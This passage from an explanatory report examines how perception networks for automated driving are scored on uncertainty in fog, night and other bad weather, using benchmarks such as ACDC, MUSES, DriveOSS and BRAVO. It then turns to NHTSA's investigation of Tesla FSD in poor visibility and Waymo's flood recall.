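But a perfectly calibrated network can also score lower than a constant confidence. A correctly labelled valid pixel with confidence *c* counts as a success only at thresholds up to *c*, so it earns an average credit of *c*. Suppose 80% of pixels are valid, with a confidence and accuracy of 0.9, and 20% are invalid, with a confidence and accuracy of 0.5. The valid pixels earn 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average. The invalid ones earn 0.75, because the correct half always counts and the wrong half counts at thresholds above 0.5. The average over all pixels is about 0.80,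 whereas a constant confidence of 1 would give 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. AUIoU is highest when confidence is 1 on valid pixels and 0 on invalid ones, whatever the network's accuracy, so the table is weak evidence about calibration.

A single well-chosen threshold gives a better result. On the earlier night photographs, the best threshold raised mean UIoU about 3 points above mean IoU for all three networks tested. The networks' softmax confidence was therefore generally lower where people couldn't see. The researchers chose that threshold using the test images, so an engineer who had to fix one in advance might gain less.

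The last row of the table, which gives a score that does not penalize errors on invalid pixels, bears on the argument about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. This raises the score by 7.9 points at night and 4.4 in fog, the largest gains of the four conditions, but the night score still reaches only 67.1. Most of the network's shortfall therefore comes from pixels that a person could identify in the bad image. The comparison leaves out pixels that nobody could identify, so it understates how much information fog and darkness destroy.

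Average scores also don't show which objects are affected. DeepLabv3+ segmented fog images better than night images overall, but it segmented people worse in fog (53.5% IoU) than at night (67.4%). Sakaridis and colleagues attribute the poor results for people, riders and bicycles in fog to the loss of contrast combined with how few pixels distant objects cover.

### More sensors and separate road users in MUSES

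MUSES extends this approach to several sensors. Brödermann and colleagues recorded with a camera, a lidar, a radar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole images. In the second round of labelling, annotators could consult the lidar and event data, a brightened copy of the image, neighbouring frames and a clear drive along the same route. This raised the share of labelled pixels by about 10 percentage points to 78.5% and produced about 1.5 times as many labelled road users and other separate objects.

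The additional labels make the test much harder. The same network scored 58.0 against the first-round labels and 46.9 against the final ones. A dataset whose annotators see only the camera image can therefore considerably overstate a network's performance, because the hardest parts of the image have no labels.

Those scores are panoptic quality (PQ), which applies when a network must separate individual road users as well as classify pixels. A predicted region matches a true one if their IoU exceeds one half. Then

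PQ = (sum of the IoUs of matched pairs) / (TP + ½ FP + ½ FN)

where TP is the number of matched pairs, FP the number of unmatched predictions and FN the number of unmatched true regions.

The uncertainty-aware version (UPQ) distinguishes two kinds of difficulty. Either a pixel's class is unclear, or its class is clear but not which object it belongs to, as at the blurred border between two parked cars. The network outputs a confidence for each kind. When that confidence is low, the score accepts any label for the pixel if it really is difficult in that way, and counts it as an error if it is easy.

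Suppose a pedestrian covers 100 pixels, 55 of them in deep shadow, and the network outlines only the other 45. The IoU is 0.45, which is too low for a match, so PQ for this pedestrian is zero. If the annotators marked the shaded pixels as difficult and the network gave them low confidence, the matching step ignores them. The IoU becomes 45/45 and the outline matches. The score then fills in the ignored pixels from the true labels, so UPQ is 1.

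A pedestrian would also count as found if the network outlined nothing but was unconfident about more than half of her pixels, as long as those pixels were difficult. This is reasonable if the planner treats uncertain regions as possibly occupied, but if the planner ignores them, the car might hit a pedestrian whom the score counts as found.

Brödermann and colleagues averaged UPQ over 256 pairs of thresholds. Constant full confidence scored 46.9, confidence derived from the network's outputs scored 44.3, and the annotators' difficulty marks scored 75.2. As in ACDC, the network's confidence scored lower than constant confidence, and averaging over thresholds may again explain part of the gap. The difficulty marks add 28 points here but only 3 for DeepLabv3+ across all of ACDC, probably because MUSES has labels for more of the hard regions and because a wild card can make a whole object count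 as correct.

The other sensors improved accuracy in every condition, as these PQ values show:

| Sensors | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 48.8 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 42.2 | 39.4 |
| Camera and event camera | 52.1 | 49.4 | 48.2 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Camera and radar | 52.9 | 49.5 | 49.9 | 46.1 | 44.8 |
| Camera and lidar | 54.2 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 48.0 |
| All four | 55.3 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 47.9 | 49.7 |

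The gain from using all four sensors was largest at night (10.3 points) and smallest in fog (3.8). Lidar emits its own light, which helps in the dark, but fog scatters its pulses. In the fog images, 22% of the labelled objects returned no lidar points. A planner that relies on lidar when the camera's predictions are uncertain would therefore benefit more at night than in fog.

### Real unknown objects

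ACDC does not evaluate objects outside its 19 classes, so testing them requires a separate benchmark. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) introduced one with two sets of real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the web, in which an unknown object can appear anywhere. For RoadObstacle21, the researchers placed objects on roads in Germany and Switzerland, and only the drivable area ahead is scored. The second task is closer to what a planner needs because it excludes objects that are not in the vehicle's way, such as one on a rooftop.

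The 2024 BRAVO challenge included images from this benchmark. The best entry scored 94.4, and the organisers' SegFormer baseline scored 60.5. The score is the harmonic mean of three percentages: AUPR, AUROC and the share of ordinary pixels that cause no false alarm at the 95% threshold. For the best entry, each of the three must be at least 85%, because a lower value would bring the mean below 94.4 even if the other two were perfect.

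These strong results come mostly from images taken in good visibility. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* describes RoadObstacle21 as recorded by day in clear weather, although Franchi and colleagues' comparison also lists some night and snow. The other set has only 100 images, so a method could fail on a whole category of objects without the score showing it.

### Unknown objects in bad weather

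Since 2025, a few benchmarks have begun to combine bad weather with unknown objects. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced ComsAmy, which covers rain, night, frost, fog, blizzards, sandstorms and clear weather. Mask2Anomaly, a leading method on earlier benchmarks, did much worse on ComsAmy's bad-weather images. This supports the results on MUAD's rendered images, where weather made unknown objects much harder to find, rather than those on *ClimaOoD*'s generated scenes, where the losses were small.

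The evidence is limited. *ClimaOoD* reports that ComsAmy contains 468 images, an average of 67 per condition. The settings also range from motorways to forests and polar regions, so a blizzard image may differ from a clear one as much in scenery as in weather.

Two other datasets use lidar. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, labelled unexpected road objects in three dimensions, but only on clear days. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, added night, rain and snow, though not fog. Their unknown objects include boxes, chairs, ladders and shopping trolleys, some placed on or beside the road and others encountered by chance. The test drives divide as follows, with the last column calculated from their counts:

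| Condition | Test drives | Lidar scans | Share of all unknown-object points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 | 1,766 | 77% |
| Cloudy | 2 | 666 | 6% |
| Rain | 2 | 618 | 6% |
| Snow | 2 | 352 | 8% |
| Night | 2 | 357 | 4% |

The main results combine all five conditions, so they mostly reflect performance in clear weather. A method could miss every unknown object at night and still detect 96% of the points. Separate scores for each condition would be based on only two drives each.

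DriveOSS is more informative about thresholds, which engineers must fix before the drive. Yan and colleagues chose the threshold that caught 95% of unknown-object points on separate validation drives, then applied it unchanged to the test drives. The best method, LIDO, had a respectable AUROC of 91.7%, but at the fixed threshold its mIoU on known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0% because so many ordinary points were counted as unknown. Its IoU for unknown objects was 1.07%, which means about 92 points were wrongly flagged or missed for every one correctly flagged. Unless the threshold missed most of the unknown-object points, almost all of these errors were false alarms.

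How well a scoring formula worked depended on the network. RbA's score had an AUROC of 89.8% with one lidar network but 45.4%, worse than guessing, with a network that combined lidar and cameras. Adding cameras raised that network's accuracy on familiar drives by 13 points but lowered AUROC for all five scores tested. Better recognition of known objects therefore did not improve detection of unknown ones, as BRAVO had already shown for camera images.

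### The BRAVO challenge

Vu and colleagues organised BRAVO to test both abilities together. Entrants in the main track could train only on Cityscapes, and the organisers then tested their networks on six sets of images:

| Subset | Content |
|---|---|
| ACDC | Real fog, night, rain and snow |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | Real unknown objects |
| Raindrops | 500 Cityscapes photographs with drops added to the lens |
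| Flares | 308 Cityscapes photographs with added light flares |
| Objects | 656 Cityscapes photographs with generated unknown objects |
| Out of context | 329 Cityscapes photographs with replaced backgrounds |

Each entry received one score for known classes (*S*), which combines mIoU, ECE and the ranking of right and wrong pixels, and one for unknown objects (*O*). Both are harmonic means of several metrics. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of the two:

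index = 2 / (1/*S* + 1/*O*)

The index is the harmonic mean of *S* and *O*, so it penalises imbalance between them. An entry with *S* = 66.3 and *O* = 22.5 had an index of 33.6, whereas the ordinary average of the two scores is 44.4.

The challenge attracted nearly 100 submissions. These are some of the results:

| Entry | *S* | *O* | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 large, fine patches, linear layer | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
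| DINOv2 giant, linear layer | 70.0 | 83.4 | 76.1 |
| DINOv2 small, linear layer | 69.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 |
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former | 49.7 | 92.1 | 64.5 |
| PixOOD | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Ensemble | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| ImageNet encoder, linear layer | 62.8 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| SegFormer baseline | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |

The winning entry put one linear layer on top of the pretrained DINOv2 encoder and fine-tuned the whole network. With the small encoder, replacing DINOv2's pretraining with ImageNet's lowered *O* by 23 points and *S* by only 6, so large-scale pretraining seems to help most with unknown objects. DINOv2's vast and varied pretraining images may have included fog and unusual objects, even though the labelled training images showed only fair weather.

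The size of the winners' lead depends on which entry they are compared with. In the organisers' table the next team scored 61.2, but *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) lists another PixOOD entry at 67.8. This entry has the same scores as one simpler PixOOD entry on the unknown-object subsets and as another on the rest. It apparently switched networks according to the subset, but a car has no advance information about whether the next street contains an unknown object.

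A second track allowed training on seven datasets, including BDD100K and the rendered dataset SHIFT, but its best index was only 62.6. Different teams entered different networks in the two tracks, so the scores don't show whether more varied training images help.

*S* and *O* were practically uncorrelated across all public entries (*R* = −0.05). For example, the Mask2Former variant had the best mIoU and the highest *O* of the DINOv2 entries but the lowest *S*, because its confidence predicted its mistakes poorly.

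The index has two weaknesses for judging a car's perception. First, calibration hardly affects it. If the winner's published ECE rose from 2 to 30 points, *S* would fall only from about 70 to 67, while if its AUPR for wrong pixels fell from 40% to 30%, *S* would fall to about 64. The ensemble in the table had an ECE of 52.7 points and still had an *S* of 64.3. Second, BRAVO tests bad weather and unknown objects on separate images, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a network can find an unknown object in fog.

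Entries sometimes ranked differently on real and altered images. An entry called "Model selection" led on images with added raindrops, scoring 76.4 against 73.9 for the best DINOv2 network. On ACDC's real photographs of bad weather, the best DINOv2 network scored 69.4 and "Model selection" 66.6. A difference of this size is unsurprising, because drops on the lens are only one of the ways bad weather affects an image.

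### Are more robust networks better calibrated?

BRAVO's figures for known classes partly agree with the 2023 finding by de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues that newer networks are more robust but not significantly better calibrated:

| Network | mIoU | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet encoder, linear layer | 44.9% | 1.7 |
| DINOv2 small, linear layer | 66.5% | 2.5 |
| SegFormer baseline | 67.4% | 30.7 |
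| DINOv2 giant, linear layer | 77.6% | 1.8 |
| DINOv2 giant, Mask2Former | 78.2% | 5.0 |

Accuracy doesn't determine calibration. SegFormer and the small DINOv2 network segment about equally well, but their ECEs differ by a factor of twelve, and the least accurate network in the table has the lowest ECE. The DINOv2 networks with a linear layer are both accurate and well calibrated, so the 2023 finding doesn't hold for every newer network. Pretraining on a very large collection can't fully explain their good calibration, since the ImageNet encoder is just as well calibrated. The simple linear layer may matter more.

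Comparisons of ECE between teams can mislead because some entrants did not submit probabilities. The PixOOD team, for example, stretched the lowest 5% of its score range over 80% of the scale to store those scores more precisely. This preserves the order of the scores but makes ECE almost meaningless.

### Errors in the labels

Even careful labels of bad-weather photographs contain errors. In the night project, two people independently labelled 20 images and agreed on 93.5% of the labelled pixels and on 95% of the invalid marks. If their mistakes fell on different pixels, each was wrong on about 3%. A perfect network with 99% confidence would then appear only about 97% accurate and have an ECE of about 2 points. ECE differences of a point or two between networks on such images are therefore hard to interpret, and a very low ECE doesn't prove near-perfect calibration.

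Careless labels can reverse the result of a network's evaluation. Sakaridis and colleagues inspected the 345 night images in BDD100K's segmentation set and found severe labelling errors in about 70% of them, often dark sky labelled as building. A network that confidently recognised the sky in such an image would be scored as confidently wrong.

Some researchers reduce the need for labels by training on unlabelled photographs. In *A Robust Semantic Segmentation Pipeline for the CVPR 2026 8th UG2+ Challenge*, adding unlabelled bad-weather images raised mIoU on WeatherProof from 0.69 to 0.79. The method uses the network's own predictions as labels wherever its confidence is at least 0.95, on the assumption that confident predictions in bad weather are usually correct. The challenge scores only accuracy, so that assumption is untested.

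The density of the fog in these photographs is also unknown. Researchers can set the density of real fog in a chamber, as Bijelic and colleagues did for lidar, but a chamber is too short to test the detection of distant pedestrians, whom fog hides first.

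## What investigations of cars in use have found

Tests on photographs assess only the network's output, but crash investigations can also show whether an uncertain output made the car slow down or alert the driver in time. The most relevant investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver assistance software, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how FSD copes with fog, glare and dust. It has not concluded that FSD has a defect, so the defect described below is an allegation.

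### The Tesla investigation

NHTSA began with four crashes reported under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driving automation. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), each car had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and an injury was reported in another.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the investigation covered about 3.2 million vehicles.

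NHTSA also changed its description of the alleged defect, which in 2024 was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) instead describes a failure of FSD's degradation detection system to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. This system, which is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough, was introduced in mid-2021, when Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. The allegation is therefore now about uncertainty, namely that FSD did not detect in time that its view of the road was poor.

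In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A separate visibility check could still have helped, because it doesn't depend on detecting the vehicle.

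Tesla started work on an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla's own analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The Associated Press (2026) made the stronger claim that those three crashes would not have occurred. Even the weaker claim may overstate the update's benefit, since Tesla could have designed it with some of these crashes in mind. The update would apparently not have affected the other six crashes.

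NHTSA is also concerned about the updated system. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. NHTSA lists no owner complaints for the case. Seven of the nine crashes came from reports under the standing order or from the media, and two from the manufacturer, so the count depends heavily on which crashes Tesla can identify from its records. NHTSA is also analysing six more recent incidents that may be related.

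On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Using the sensor's readings more directly could preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover light lost to fog or detail from pixels already at their maximum value.

### What the regulator asks

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla on 2 July 2026, contains 24 numbered requests. Several of them amount to performance measures for an uncertainty estimate in a car. NHTSA asks for the time

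- from when an obscured area first comes into view to when FSD recognises it;
- from that recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage;
- from the first detection of poor visibility to the alert;
- from the alert to disengagement.

It also asks Tesla for the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately FSD measures relative speed in each. It asks Tesla to include the visibility or fog density for these figures where known. Most datasets of real fog lack this information.

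The intervals matter because a car keeps moving while its software and driver respond. Suppose that a Tesla enters a cloud of dust at 100 km/h, and that its driver relies entirely on the alert. With assumed times for each stage, it covers these distances:

| Stage | Assumed time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Software recognises poor visibility | 1 s | 28 m |
| Software issues the alert | 0.5 s | 14 m |
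| Driver takes over and starts to brake | 2 s | 56 m |
| Car brakes at 6 m/s² until it stops | 4.6 s | 64 m |

The total is 162 m. If a stationary vehicle is 100 m ahead when the car enters the dust, the driver barely starts braking before the car hits it at about 98 km/h. To stop within 100 m, the car would have to enter the dust at no more than 70 km/h, or 53 km/h if the software needed 3 seconds instead of 1 to recognise the dust.

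ECE and AUROC do not measure time or distance, so they can hide such a delay. Suppose that a test compares images from a ten-minute drive in fog with images from clear drives. A visibility score separates the two perfectly, except that foggy images score like clear ones for a short time after the car enters the fog. AUROC is 0.9996 if this delay lasts half a second and 0.9975 if it lasts 3 seconds. Few researchers would care about a difference of 0.002, but at 100 km/h the car travels 83 m into the fog before the slower system reacts, compared with 14 m for the faster one. ECE would also change little, because it averages over all the images.

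Some of the other information NHTSA requests is closer to laboratory scores. It wants the numbers of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, and the threshold that Tesla used. Unlike FPR95, these counts would describe performance at the threshold used in the car. In the letter, NHTSA also requests the number of training, validation and test examples that show fog, glare or airborne dust, and ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers the software.

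NHTSA asks separately about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether these changes made the software miss more real cases. Raising a detection threshold normally reduces false detections but increases missed ones. A driver who has experienced many false alarms may ignore a real one, so Tesla has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to reduce false alarms.

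A correct estimate doesn't help if the driver doesn't notice the alert. According to the letter, a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and what Tesla knew about the effect on drivers' ability to respond. It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk replied to someone who had posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this has less reason to watch the road when visibility gets worse.

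Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. Fog hardly affects automotive radar, so the title is suggestive, but it isn't enough to judge Tesla's reasoning.

The investigation will reveal little about ordinary rain and darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear, and notes that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may clear darkness. A good result for Tesla would therefore not settle how well its software judges its own reliability at night, which was the hardest condition in several of the experiments described earlier.

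Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public reply and no recall for this alleged defect. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the case as an engineering analysis and gave no outcome. Tesla may have answered confidentially or received more time. NHTSA gave Tesla five extra weeks in a separate investigation of traffic violations by cars using FSD, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*.

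Investigations don't always end in a recall. On 4 December 2026, NHTSA denied a petition about sudden acceleration in about 2.2 million Teslas and judged that driver error was the likely cause, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. The visibility case has stronger support at this stage, because NHTSA opened it on its own initiative and upgraded it after reviewing Tesla's material, but its outcome is undecided.

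### Waymo's flood recall

Waymo operates taxis without drivers, so its cars can't hand control to someone at the wheel when a situation is doubtful. On 20 April 2026, one of them reached a flooded section of a road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away. The car was empty, and nobody was hurt.

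Waymo recalled all 3,791 driving systems in its driverless cars. The company says the defect may cause a car on a faster road to slow down but not stop when it detects a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross.

Waymo stated in the filing that the car detected the water, but left the field for the cause blank. This suggests, but does not prove, that the fault lay in what the car did with the detection. The perception system may have underestimated the water's depth, or it may have reported a serious risk to which the planner gave too little weight.

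NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed for a recall two months later, is more specific. It says that the company's cars might enter motorway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

Slowing down helps less at a flooded road than in fog. Muddy water hides the road surface from any distance, so a car that approaches slowly may still be unable to measure the water's depth when it reaches the edge.

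Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads. On the day of the incident, it tightened the weather limits on where and when the cars may drive and changed their maps. It could update every car at once because it owns them all. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) states that the permanent remedy is still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

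Such limits reduce how often a car meets conditions it handles badly, but they don't improve its perception or its planner. They also depend on knowing about a flood before the car reaches it. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that Waymo suspended its service in Dallas and five other cities in May, after online videos showed two of its cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta. All the recalled systems already had the interim limits by then. The limits apparently did not keep these two cars out of the water, though it is unclear from the article whether they drove into it or the water rose around them.

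### Crashes without a count of safe miles

Nobody has published how far Teslas drive with FSD in fog, glare or dust, so the nine crashes can't be turned into a rate. The rate would be nine crashes per million km if the cars had driven 1 million km in such conditions, but 0.09 if they had driven 100 million km. Even a known rate would need to be compared with that of human drivers in similar conditions, because people also crash more easily when they can't see.

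The data NHTSA requested in its letter would not completely fill this gap. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage for each driving mode and vehicle model, but not for a breakdown by weather, and only since July 2024, which is after the fatal crash of November 2023. Nine is also a small number of crashes. If crashes happen independently, a count of nine is compatible with an expected number anywhere from about 4 to 17, before any allowance for under-reporting.

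Crash files also leave out the times when the software worked. Suppose that FSD enters fog 10,000 times, warns the driver in time on 9,900 occasions and warns too late on the other 100, nine of which end in a crash. All nine crash files would show a late warning, although the software was on time in 99% of cases. If every warning had been late but drivers had avoided a crash in all but nine cases, the files could look the same. Crash files can show that late warnings occur on public roads and can precede fatal crashes, which no test on photographs can do, but they don't reveal how often warnings are late or how many false alarms drivers receive along with the timely warnings.

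The companies have much of the missing data, but they don't have to publish it. Tesla can ask NHTSA to keep parts of its answers confidential and can file a redacted version for the public. In November 2026, Tesla answered 21 questions from NHTSA about its new car, the Cybercab. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public document contained no information at all. A reply about visibility could be just as uninformative to outsiders, even if NHTSA received everything it requested.

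The figures that companies publish can be hard to interpret. Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November 2026 and claimed a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* notes that Tesla did not disclose the absolute figures. An improvement from one intervention per 1,000 km to one per 25,000 km would fit the claim, and so would an improvement from one per 10,000 km to one per 250,000 km. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* adds that the new version is supposed to adapt better to bad weather, but the 25-fold figure isn't specific to bad weather. The same update makes driver attention monitoring less strict in the faster driving modes, which makes timely alerts more important.

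Neither company has published what its software computed before these incidents, which is the most important gap in the evidence on uncertainty estimation. A Tesla's networks may have computed with high confidence that the road was clear, in which case the estimate was wrong. Alternatively, the estimated uncertainty may have risen but stayed below the threshold for an alert, or the driver may have missed the alert. All three failures can look like the same late reaction from outside the car, but the first calls for better training, the second for a lower threshold and the third for a more noticeable alert. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the confidence threshold behind each alert and, for every crash, the video, the vehicle's logs and the time of the last visibility alert. Together, these could show which failure occurred.
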